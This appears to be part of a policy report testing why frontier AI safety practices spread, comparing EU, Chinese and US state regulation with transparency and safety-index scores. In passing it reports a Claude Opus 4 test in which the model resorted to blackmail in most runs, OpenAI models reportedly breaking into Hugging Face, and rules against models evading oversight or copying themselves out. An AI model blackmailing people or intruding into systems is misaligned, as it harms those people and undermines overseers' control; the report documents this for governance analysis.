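If market access spreads safety practices, companies should adopt a practice once a government with a large market makes it a condition of sale, or once they expect it to. China, the European Union and several American states regulated different practices at different times, so the order of events gives a rough test of this explanation.

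### Which practices came before the law

The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021 and published the final law in July 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but fines became possible only a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that new models had to comply during that first year, although the European Commission could not yet demand information or order a recall.

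The table compares the first legal duties in the EU and the United States with early examples of each practice. The American duties come from California's SB 53.

| Practice | Early adoption | First EU duty | First American duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 30 developers by April 2024 | August 2025, to disclose it | January 2026, to publish restrictions on use |
| Content safeguards | In use with GPT-4, March 2023 | August 2025, for the most capable models | January 2026, to describe safeguards against catastrophic risk |
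| System card | Published with GPT-4, March 2023 | August 2025, as a report to the regulator | January 2026, as a public report |
| Weight security | Seven companies pledged it in July 2023 | August 2025 | January 2026, to describe it |
| Internal deployment rules | OpenAI, in part, April 2025; Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Unclear | January 2026, to describe them and report on risks |
| Pause commitment | Anthropic, September 2023; 16 companies, May 2024 | August 2025, for companies that signed the Code of Practice | None |

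Leading developers had adopted or promised five of the six practices more than a year before the EU or California required them. The exception is internal deployment, on which Google DeepMind published its rule one month after the EU's duties began and in the same month that California's governor signed SB 53. The practice whose timing best fits legal pressure is thus a process practice, the opposite of what trading-up theory predicts.

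Companies may have acted early because they expected a law. But the 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and the European Parliament added one later. When Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, it could have expected some European regulation but could not have known the final terms.

### China's content rules

Only China had a binding rule on one of these practices for most of the test period. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require output to respect "core socialist values" and forbid, among other things, discrimination and incitement to subversion. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. By the end of March 2025,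 providers had completed filing for 346 services. The regulator can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document setting out how to do the assessment. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and at most 5 percent of the second, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse everything. Officials can run the same kind of test on the finished service without entering the company.

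China's approval requirement is close to a pure product standard enforced through market access. The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public. But the assessment also covers how the model is made. A provider must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. China can impose this process rule because the provider needs approval for the product.

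The practices of Chinese developers largely match what their government requires. Chinese law requires them to label AI-generated text but not to publish a safety framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai all label such text, and none of them has published a framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index thought the three companies owed their ratings more to Chinese regulation than to their own leadership on safety. They described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". The 2024 technical document calls for providers to pay attention to biological weapons and to models that copy themselves, but it sets no test for either.

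Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises about process. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed an industry alliance's safety commitments, which covered safety teams, testing and the security of data and infrastructure. The standards committee published a governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, helped write a framework for severe risks in July 2025. Chinese developers therefore had guidance to follow, and may do more than they publish. Wan and colleagues caution that Chinese companies may also work with their government in ways the Transparency Index does not capture.

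Content safeguards varied in strength between Chinese developers despite China's rules. On HELM Safety, Alibaba's model scored highest of all in 2026, while DeepSeek's was among the weakest. The filing concentrates on political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass it and still do poorly on a Western benchmark of other harms.

### European duties that reach inside the company

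The AI Act makes some process practices, in Scharpf's sense, a condition of selling a model in Europe. Its Article 55, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Developers must assess and reduce risks that may come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and the European Commission's *Recital 115* extends that protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle.

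Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The table lists some of the chapter's requirements, taken from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| Subject | What a signatory promises |
|---|---|
| Weight security | To state which attackers its security should stop, register every device that stores unreleased weights, and check at least every six months who has access |
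| Insiders | To run background checks on people who could reach the weights, and to isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out |
| Deciding whether to proceed | To develop, sell or use a model only if its risks are acceptable |
| Risk reports | To complete a full assessment before sale, and usually to update the report on its most capable models every six months |
| Outside testing | To use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can find no qualified evaluator |
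| Incidents | To tell the regulator about a serious security breach, including theft of weights, within five days |

As with its ban on fur, the EU is using access to its market to enforce a process rule. If the Code works, securing model weights should spread for the same reason that cleaner car exhausts did, which is that companies want to keep selling in a large market.

However, the Code leaves companies considerable freedom. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the Commission's AI Office. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had already signed the Code, loosened its public pledge to pause. Whether its new policy satisfies the Code depends on how the AI Office interprets "acceptable".

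The security requirements also depend on what other companies release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for a single model, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But if a Chinese developer published the weights of a very strong model, every weaker model in Europe would become exempt at once. The exemption resembles the competitor clauses in companies' own frameworks, except that a regulator has endorsed it.

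Rules that apply when a product enters the market are harder to apply to internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only inside the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to a recital under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Internal use normally involves such a system, so the recital could cover it. The EU's authority is clearer over a model that the company later wants to sell than over one it keeps to itself.

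### Enforcement and signatories

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, wherever the developer is based (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million and lose its European sales.

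The Commission has few staff to use these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff, whereas the chairs of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Commission's AI safety unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). A regulator that lacks such information cannot easily enforce a process rule, even if it has the power to refuse entry.

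The AI Office has also allowed for delay, which fits the cost explanation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories may need time to put the Code's measures in place, and gives the cybersecurity requirements as an example.

By the Commission's own count, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 organisations have signed the whole Code.

| Position on the Code | Companies |
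|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others |

Five of the six Frontier Model Forum members signed the EU code of practice in full. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, while the American government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta declined, but the EU AI Act still applies to models it sells in Europe. A signature therefore shows how a company intends to comply, but little about how strict its practices are.

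xAI's choice is awkward for the product-process distinction. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reports that the company said it supported AI safety. It accepted the chapter that reaches furthest into a developer's own operations and refused the ones on transparency and copyright. One possible reason is the legal risk of documenting training data, which the safety chapter largely avoids.

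### American state laws on internal use

California regulates process more openly than the EU does. SB 53 applies most of its requirements to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers' frameworks must describe how they secure unreleased weights and assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the developers must also review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and send regulators confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter. The law does not clearly define extensive use.

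California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework. For a company with billions in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is much larger. SB 53 also does not let California keep a model off the market. The law may still influence companies because a violation would be public, or because most leading American developers are headquartered in the state.

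New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose provisions on internal use are nearly identical to California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

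Other states have thus copied a Californian rule and in places tightened it, as they did with car exhausts, but this time the rule concerns process. The economies of scale that mattered to carmakers played no part, since a developer that has written one framework can send it to three states at little extra cost. Imitation between legislatures explains the spread at least as well as trade does, as it did when Hungary copied Germany's limits on waste water.

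The federal government did control market access in one case. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department relied on export-control powers. It directly used the control over market access that trading-up theory describes, but there was no published standard that other developers could meet in advance.

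### Scores by region

Mistral, the only company from an EU country in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, ranked last of nine, although European developers should do well if strict home regulation produces safer companies. The regional averages below are new calculations from the Future of Life Institute's published scores, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Region | Companies | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
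| United States, including Google DeepMind | 5 | 1.78 | 0.65–2.66 |
| China | 3 | 0.74 | 0.47–0.88 |
| European Union | 1 | 0.33 | – |

American companies scored higher on average, but xAI scored below both Alibaba and Z.ai. The gap between the best and worst American companies was almost twice as wide as the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Companies also get credit in the index for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and for answering the institute's survey, so some indicators favour companies that deal with Western governments and campaigners.

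Published safety frameworks show the same regional pattern. Nine of the twelve developers on METR's list are American, and none comes from the EU or China. Mistral promised a framework at Seoul and later signed the EU Code, which also requires one for models with systemic risk. But under the Code, a developer gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary. If its models are capable enough to fall under the Code, Mistral could therefore comply and still score poorly in an index of public documents.

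Two facts weaken Mistral's rank as evidence against the market-access explanation. The AI Act applies to every company that sells in Europe, so it gives American and European developers the same reason to comply. The institute also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. Mistral's rank is clearer evidence against the idea that strict rules at home make a company a leader in safety.

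Regional differences in transparency scores are smaller. Wan and colleagues found that American companies scored higher than others in 2025, and that Code signatories scored higher than non-signatories. Both differences came mostly from downstream disclosures, such as information about usage policies. The averages in the next table come from the published company scores, and the last column is a new calculation.

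| Comparison | First group | Second group | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American companies (9) and others (4) | 43.0 | 35.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Code signatories (8) and non-signatories (5) | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 |

IBM's score of 95 accounts for most of the American advantage. The gap between signatories and non-signatories also depends on how one classifies xAI, which scored 14. Wan and colleagues counted xAI as a signatory, although it had refused the Code's transparency chapter. Moving xAI to the non-signatories, with IBM included, widens the gap to about 19 points.

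The Code probably did not cause this gap. Wan and colleagues gathered most of their information in May and June 2025, before the Code came out in July, and they do not believe it affected how much companies disclosed. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it. English-language searches may also have missed some of what companies elsewhere disclosed, although a Chinese speaker on the team checked Alibaba and DeepSeek.

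Those two companies received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators, tied for the closest match of any pair. A calculation from their scores shows that both disclosed enough on only 23 of these indicators and neither did on the other 65. Since most of the matches are cases where neither company disclosed enough, they are weak evidence of whether Chinese rules made the companies' practices converge.

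### The 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI law would spread through both companies' products and foreign legislation. They based this partly on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which had changed business practices and laws in other countries. The table compares their main expectations with events up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Outcome so far |
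|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices, outside Europe | Too early to judge: the EU postponed the main rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Developers of foundation models may also meet EU requirements elsewhere | Some frameworks now reflect the Code, but most developers wrote theirs before it |
| There is a modest chance that labels for AI-generated content will spread | The EU duty began in August 2026, and more than 180 organisations signed a related code |
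| China is likelier than the United States to copy EU law | American states passed laws that overlap with the Code; China's content rules came before the AI Act |
| The United States is unlikely to be stricter than the EU | Three states address internal use more explicitly |
| Chinese rules are unlikely to change products abroad | Little sign of an effect on Western developers |

The forecast has been most accurate where it was cautious. Siegmann and Anderljung said only that foundation models might play a role, because the proposal did not yet regulate them. They also said that Californian rules might influence federal law, although so far those rules have influenced other states instead.

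The strongest evidence of a Brussels effect on frontier developers is in their safety frameworks. Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025. Wan and colleagues link this addition to the EU Code, which names the same risk. The Future of Life Institute observed that five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. These frameworks are process documents, and a developer may be able to use the same one for several governments. For example, a template from METR (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53.

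Companies have also influenced governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks with danger thresholds before the EU Code adopted a similar structure, and the Code's drafters took comments from developers. This resembles Golub's finding that common European process standards often formalised what most countries were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might come to shape global expectations. If so, the EU may be spreading a standard that began in American companies.

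Other documents show little influence from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only Mistral named the AI Act, in a supplementary document. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), which examined Hugging Face about a month after new transparency duties began, found 1,394 documentation pages that named the Act. Of these, 1,128 (81 percent) contained mostly short statements about who was responsible for complying. Few explained how anyone had complied. A publisher can follow the Act without naming it, so these counts may miss some of its effect.

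### Worldwide and regional versions

Privacy law provided the clearest test of market access in this period. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. When the service returned four weeks later, OpenAI asked new Italian users for their date of birth and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also let users everywhere switch off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training. OpenAI may have planned that last change anyway, but the first two show how easily a software company can limit its compliance with a rule to one region.

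Meta instead withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 gave people and companies based there no right to use those versions. Meta could do this because the models were free, so withholding them lost it little direct revenue. Google told Wan and colleagues that it may also release models country by country, testing its safeguards along the way. Such staged releases make regional differences easy to maintain, at least for a while.

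The EU's rule on labelling AI-generated content may or may not change what companies do elsewhere. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that images, video and audio must now carry machine-readable marks in Europe. Gao adds that OpenAI, which signed the related code, has extended its hidden watermarks to audio and plans to cover text later. Using one marking system everywhere may be simpler than checking where each user lives. But OpenAI already had the technique and might have extended it without the EU rule.

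Chinese content rules have spread furthest through model weights. DeepSeek can filter its own chatbot, but when it published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, users abroad found that the model itself avoided many topics that China censors. DeepSeek had evidently not trained a separate version for foreign users. A month later the American search company Perplexity released a retrained R1 that answered questions on those topics. A Chinese product rule had thus spread abroad through training, as trading-up theory predicts when a second version costs too much, but foreign users who disliked the rule could pay to retrain the model without it.

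## Comparisons that separate product type from cost, visibility and firm strategy

Many product practices are also inexpensive and easy to see, so a gap between product and process practices does not show which of these features caused it. Comparing practices that differ mainly in one feature is more informative. The 2025 Transparency Index allows several such comparisons because it scored the same 13 companies on closely related disclosures. The counts in the table come from Wan and colleagues, but the pairings are this report's own.

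| More common disclosure | Less common disclosure | What stays roughly the same | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of capability tests (12 companies) | Results of risk tests, at release (4) | Both describe the product | Commercial payoff |
| List of mitigations (8) | Tests of how well they work (3) | Both concern the same safeguards | Burden |
| Results of capability tests (12) | Code and prompts for repeating them (2) | Both concern the same tests | Burden and exposure to checking |
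| Name of the compute provider (9) | Amount of compute in the final training run (2) | Both describe the process and cost little to state | Commercial sensitivity |

Both disclosures in each row are the same type, so the product-process distinction does not predict a gap between them. Yet the gaps are as large as many of those between product and process practices.

### Capability tests and risk tests

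Companies usually publish capability and risk results in the same document, and outsiders can see whether either is missing. Every company except Midjourney published capability results, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published adequate risk results when they released their models. Eight companies therefore published capability results without adequate risk results, and none did the reverse. If each kind were equally likely to appear without the other, the chance that all eight companies would publish the same kind would be about 1 in 128.

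Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to commercial incentives. Good capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits from customers the model harms. Five more companies (Amazon, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Writer) listed the risks they had considered but earned no point for test results at release, so ignorance of the risks does not explain why they didn't report results.

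The scoring rules account for part of the gap. Stanford CRFM could give the capability point for an incomplete set of results, but it gave the risk point only to companies that reported results for most of the risks on their own lists. Risk tests may also cost more, since some need specialists in biology or computer security.

Some companies publish unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which Stanford CRFM quotes, reported that the model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one test. Firm strategy can explain this too, because such disclosures may earn Anthropic a reputation for candour. But an explanation that fits both silence and candour is hard to disprove. Testing it requires specifying in advance which companies are expected to be candid, for example those whose customers pay for caution.

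### Listing safeguards and measuring them

Companies disclosed less about their mitigations, the measures they take in training to reduce a model's risks, as each disclosure demanded more of them:

- Eight companies listed their mitigations.
- Five of those (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) also matched each mitigation to a risk.
- Three of the five (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well the mitigations worked.
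- No company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

The first step can take a sentence or two, but the third requires a company to run its risk tests with and without the mitigation. OpenAI compared versions of its o3 model that lacked refusals with the version it planned to release. It also tested a monitor for dangerous biology requests. The monitor caught 98.7 percent of them and missed four, which implies a test set of about 300. Anthropic reported that its model gave harmless responses to 98.76 percent of a set of harmful requests after the company added its stronger safeguards.

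Even the figure of three depends on lenient scoring. Stanford CRFM gave the point to OpenAI, which had not measured two of its training methods separately, and to Anthropic, whose results did not cover every mitigation.

The decline fits the cost explanation, but other things also changed between steps. A company that measures its safeguards may find that they work badly, and one that releases its tests lets others look for mistakes. Anthropic also said it kept some tests private for safety reasons, because they contain dangerous information and because publication could put the questions into future training data, which would raise models' scores without making them safer.

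### Weight security in both studies

The share of companies that disclosed anything about weight security roughly doubled, from five of 16 in the White House study to eight of 13 in the 2025 Transparency Index, but only six companies appear in both.

| Company | White House points, end of 2024 (out of 3) | Weight-theft point, 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | Yes | Company |
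| Anthropic | 2 | Yes | Index team |
| Google | 1 | Yes | Company |
| IBM | 0 | Yes | Company |
| Meta | 0 | No | Company |
| OpenAI | 2 | Yes | Company |

Among these six companies, the number that disclosed something rose from four to five, and only IBM changed. The apparent doubling therefore came mostly from comparing different sets of companies. IBM's point does not necessarily mean better security, because its flagship model is free to download and a company can earn the point by stating that it takes no measures.

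Six of the seven companies that Stanford CRFM (2025) lists as having written their own reports earned the weight-theft point, compared with two of the six whose reports the index team prepared. This fits Wan and colleagues' view that the index itself prompted some of the disclosures. But with so few companies, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in the same direction about 9 percent of the time.

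Asking does not explain every case. OpenAI earned its point by citing a public blog post. Anthropic did not write a report, but it had published details of the security controls its policy required for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave its network and a rule that sensitive actions need two people. Meta wrote a report but did not earn the point.

This comparison shows how much the measured adoption of a hidden practice depends on the method used. It doesn't show that visibility changes the practice itself. That would require evidence that companies tightened their security because outsiders could see it.

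Companies may also tell governments more without telling the public more. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, which covers 13 organisations, found that developers increasingly share information privately and that voluntary commitments and recent laws are also moving toward private sharing. A public index would miss improvements in weight security that a developer reported only to a regulator.

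### A filter for customers but not for contractors

An incident at Anthropic allows the opposite comparison, with the same company and safeguard in different settings. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons requests in its public service when it released Claude Opus 4. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company had left the filters off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors.

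Anthropic had already built the filters, so it had already paid most of the cost of developing them for contractors. The distinction between a product and the company's own use of it fits this case better than cost does. Visibility fits equally well, because outsiders could test the public service but not what contractors used. A mistake could also have caused the gap, and one incident is not enough evidence to rule that out.

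The public learned of the gap from one of Anthropic's own risk reports, which its 2026 policy requires. An Anthropic risk report also covers weight security and the monitoring of employees' use of the company's coding tool. Regular reports like these could eventually separate the effect of visibility from that of product type, since they make internal practices visible without turning them into product features.

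### What the cost figures show

Published figures for the cost of safety practices are scarce and hard to compare. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, but that is one company's figure. RAND's security levels give the attacker's budget, not the defender's.

Only two companies in the Transparency Index disclosed what their models cost to build. IBM put the total for one Granite model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for early experiments, the main training run and later training. Writer, the other company, estimated $7 million to $8 million, mostly for computing power. Neither breakdown has a line for safety testing or security. The index also covered how companies divide their computing power between teams, which could have shown how much goes to safety work,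 but none of the five Frontier Model Forum members disclosed this.

The next table ranks the practices roughly from least to most burdensome and shows how common each was in 2025. The ranking is a judgment based on the findings in earlier sections.

| Practice | Type | Main cost | How common in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Product | Little to write; staff to enforce | All 13 companies in the Transparency Index |
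| System card | Product (doubtful) | Little once tests exist; may delay release | All five leading American developers, some late |
| Content safeguards | Product | Training, staff and harmless requests refused | Promised in all 12 safety frameworks |
| Weight security | Process | Hardware and slower research | Promised in 11 of 12 frameworks |
| Internal deployment rules | Process | Monitoring, testing and delayed research | One clear promise of assessment in 12 frameworks |
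| Pause commitment | Process (doubtful) | Nothing until triggered, then possibly the company's lead | Conditions for halting deployment in 9 of 12 frameworks |

Neither cost nor type predicts well how common each practice is. Content safeguards and weight security are expensive, yet companies promised them more often than a halt to deployment, which they can promise without spending anything. Type does slightly better because the three product practices are the most common, but weight security trails content safeguards by only one framework. The three columns of evidence come from different groups of companies, and the frameworks come only from developers willing to publish one.

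Cost is better at explaining how far companies take a practice. Companies list safeguards more often than they measure them, and they publish capability results more often than what others would need to repeat the tests. The White House scores showed the same pattern for information sharing, where every company joined a forum but only two shared information about risks with the government.

Some disclosures remain rare even though they take little effort. A developer already knows how much computing power its final training run used and could publish the number in a sentence, but only IBM and Writer did. Nine companies named their compute provider, which takes about as little effort to disclose but is less informative to competitors. Because the provider is often public knowledge, this comparison does not completely separate sensitivity from visibility.

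The delay a practice causes can matter more than the labour it requires. A six-page system card takes little effort compared with training a model, but waiting for it could hold up a release. In a thread on X that Fortune reported, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, wrote that Google's late and thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed to a "race to the bottom" as companies hurried models to market. Google said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had broken its commitments. If Bankston is right, competition can weaken a visible product practice that takes little effort as well as a hidden one that takes a lot.

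If money were the main constraint, large companies should also disclose more than small ones. Wan and colleagues report average scores of 46.4 for established technology companies and 35.6 for start-ups. However, the averages recalculated from their company scores and their lists of companies in each group are 41.0 and 40.4. The published gap seems to depend on counting xAI as a start-up, although their list places it among the established companies. Company size therefore predicts little about disclosure, even though the largest developers led on safety practices in the White House scores.

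Future of Life Institute reviewers found in late 2025 that most companies remained far behind the leaders on basic transparency and governance. Cost probably does not explain that part of the gap, because any frontier developer can afford to publish a basic policy.

### Business customers

Wan and colleagues classified companies as business-focused if they offered direct API access to their flagship model but no consumer app, consumer-focused if they offered only an app, and hybrid if they offered both. The table averages the published scores within each group. These averages are new calculations, but the overall pattern had already been reported.

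| Subject | Business-focused (4) | Hybrid (7) | Consumer-focused (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 68 | 30 | 23 |
| Data acquisition | 67% | 14% | 17% |
| Compute | 58% | 11% | 11% |
| Risks | 60% | 23% | 10% |
| Downstream mitigations | 100% | 66% | 60% |
| Acceptable use policy | 80% | 69% | 50% |
| Companies with the weight-theft point | 4 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 |

The business-focused companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) led the hybrid companies by only 11 percentage points on acceptable use policies, but by 47 on compute and 52 on data acquisition. If customers caused the difference, they rewarded openness about process more than openness about product.

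Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses want this. A company that builds a service on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it may ask where the training data came from and how the developer tested the model. IBM cites such information when advertising its models. Consumers are less able to use it. The same reasoning explains why buyers spread ISO 14001 among their suppliers even though the standard governs process.

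There are three reasons to doubt that customers explain the whole gap. First, all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which generally raises scores. That accounts for only part of the gap, because among companies that wrote reports, these four still averaged 68, compared with 36 for Google, Meta and OpenAI. Second, Amazon's score of 39 was close to the average for those three. Third, most of the business-focused group's lead on compute comes from IBM and Writer.

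Second, no business-focused company that declined to write a report received a score. Stanford's team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, which is the opposite of Wan and colleagues' explanation. The four business-focused companies that took part may be unusually open.

Third, companies that sell to businesses show no similar advantage in the White House scores. Several of the companies that signed in September 2023, including Cohere, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce, sell mainly to other businesses. The September signatories scored far lower on average than the first round. Business customers may reward companies for documents about a model but not for the wider safety measures in the commitments.

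### Why Forum members scored alike

In the 2025 index, the total scores of the five Frontier Model Forum members had a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 29 for the other eight companies. Wan and colleagues place the members exactly in the middle of the ranking, though the company scores imply that DeepSeek, a non-member, finished one point ahead of Meta.

Their explanation is that large companies avoid very low scores but gain little from high ones, which fits firm strategy. A low score could embarrass a well-known company in front of customers and politicians. A high score would require it to reveal information that competitors or opposing lawyers could use. The clustering also fits visibility, since the companies appear to care how an outside ranking makes them look.

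Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although it may coordinate how they meet voluntary commitments. Two members, Google and Meta, answered differently when asked how they acquired training data. Google wrote that it used "most of these industry methods" and received no point, according to Stanford CRFM. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* shows that Meta named public datasets, licensed data and material from its own services, and earned the point. Both are large consumer technology companies that wrote their own reports, so neither size nor the reporting method explains this difference.

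Wan and colleagues attribute scores on the index as a whole more to the priority each company gives transparency than to industry-wide pressures. Their best evidence is the range of scores, since companies under similar legal and commercial pressure can disclose almost everything or almost nothing. But this explanation is partly circular, because disclosing more is part of what it means to prioritize transparency. Priority would explain more if researchers could measure it independently of the scores, for instance by the number of staff who work on disclosure.

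### Scoring the explanations

The next table compares the earlier predictions for each practice with the evidence, mainly from 2023 to 2025. A prediction is a hit if published evidence fits it, a miss if the evidence conflicts with it, and untestable if the evidence cannot settle it. These marks are this report's own judgments and cover only what companies published or outsiders could test.

| Practice | Trading up | Cost | Visibility | Firm strategy |
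|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Content safeguards | Hit on presence, miss on strength | Hit | Miss | Untestable |
| System card | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Weight security | Hit | Untestable | Hit | Hit |
| Internal deployment rules | Hit | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Pause commitment | Hit on weakening, miss on signing | Hit | Miss | Untestable |

All four explanations predicted roughly what happened with usage policies, system cards and internal deployment rules, so these practices do not help distinguish between them. Their rows supply 12 of the 17 full hits in the table. The system card marks are also lenient. If spreading required companies to publish a card with every major release, the missing and late cards of 2025 would count against the trading up and visibility explanations.

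Content safeguards are more informative. Nearly all leading models refuse plainly harmful requests, as trading-up theory predicts, but their resistance to jailbreaks varies widely. Cost could explain this pattern if strong protection is more expensive than simple refusals, which is plausible, though good figures are lacking. Visibility explains it less well because outsiders can test resistance to jailbreaks too. Most of these test results date from 2026, so for this row we assume that the differences were at least as large a year earlier. We can't test the firm-strategy explanation here without evidence of how much caution each company's customers want.

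Written promises to secure model weights were common but varied in detail, which fits both the trading-up and visibility explanations. The firm-strategy explanation predicted that companies with private models would do more. Six of the eight companies with private flagship models disclosed measures against theft, compared with two of the five with open ones. The cost explanation predicted that only the largest developers would have strong security. The White House scores support this, but AI21 Labs, Mistral and Writer also disclosed measures in 2025. Nobody has published what any of these companies spends on security, so the cost prediction remains untested.

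Pause commitments count against the visibility explanation because companies openly rewrote their public promises, whereas it predicted that they would keep the promises and change little in practice. The cost explanation predicted that many companies would sign and that some would retreat as the pledge became more likely to bind them, which is close to what happened. Trading-up theory is consistent with the retreat but not with the number of signatures.

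As a matter of strategy, firms linked these pledges to the threat of law. During the period, that threat weakened when the American government rescinded its 2023 executive order on AI and grew when the European Union and California adopted binding rules. A retreat from the pledges could therefore be read as relief at weaker regulation or caution about stronger regulation, but no company has given either as its reason.

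The explanations also differ in how easily their predictions could fail. Trading-up theory predicts that a process practice "stays patchy or weakens", which covers most possible outcomes and is therefore easy to get right. The prediction "Many sign; some withdraw when it becomes costly" could more easily have failed because it specifies an order of events. Counting correct predictions would treat the two as equally demanding.

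### Few companies, imitation and hindsight

The industry has few frontier developers, and they do not act independently. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of 100 indicators. Calculated from their scores, those 85 consist of 33 indicators on which both earned the point and 52 on which neither did. Amazon and Google matched on 82. Such similarity could come from shared incentives, staff who read competitors' documents, or indicators that are easy or hard for everyone.

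Imitation is clearer for usage policies, which developers have copied from one another, and for clauses about careless competitors, which appeared in several safety frameworks within a year. If one company adopts a practice because of its cost and four others copy it, all five seem to support the cost explanation, but only the first made an independent decision.

Under a standard formula, *n* companies with an average correlation of *r* with one another provide about as much information about the industry's average as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent companies. Thirteen companies with a modest correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about four independent ones (13 / 3.4), and at a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to fewer than two. The true correlation is unknown and differs between practices, but the odds of 1 in 128 for the capability and risk tests overstate the evidence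 because they assume that eight companies decided separately.

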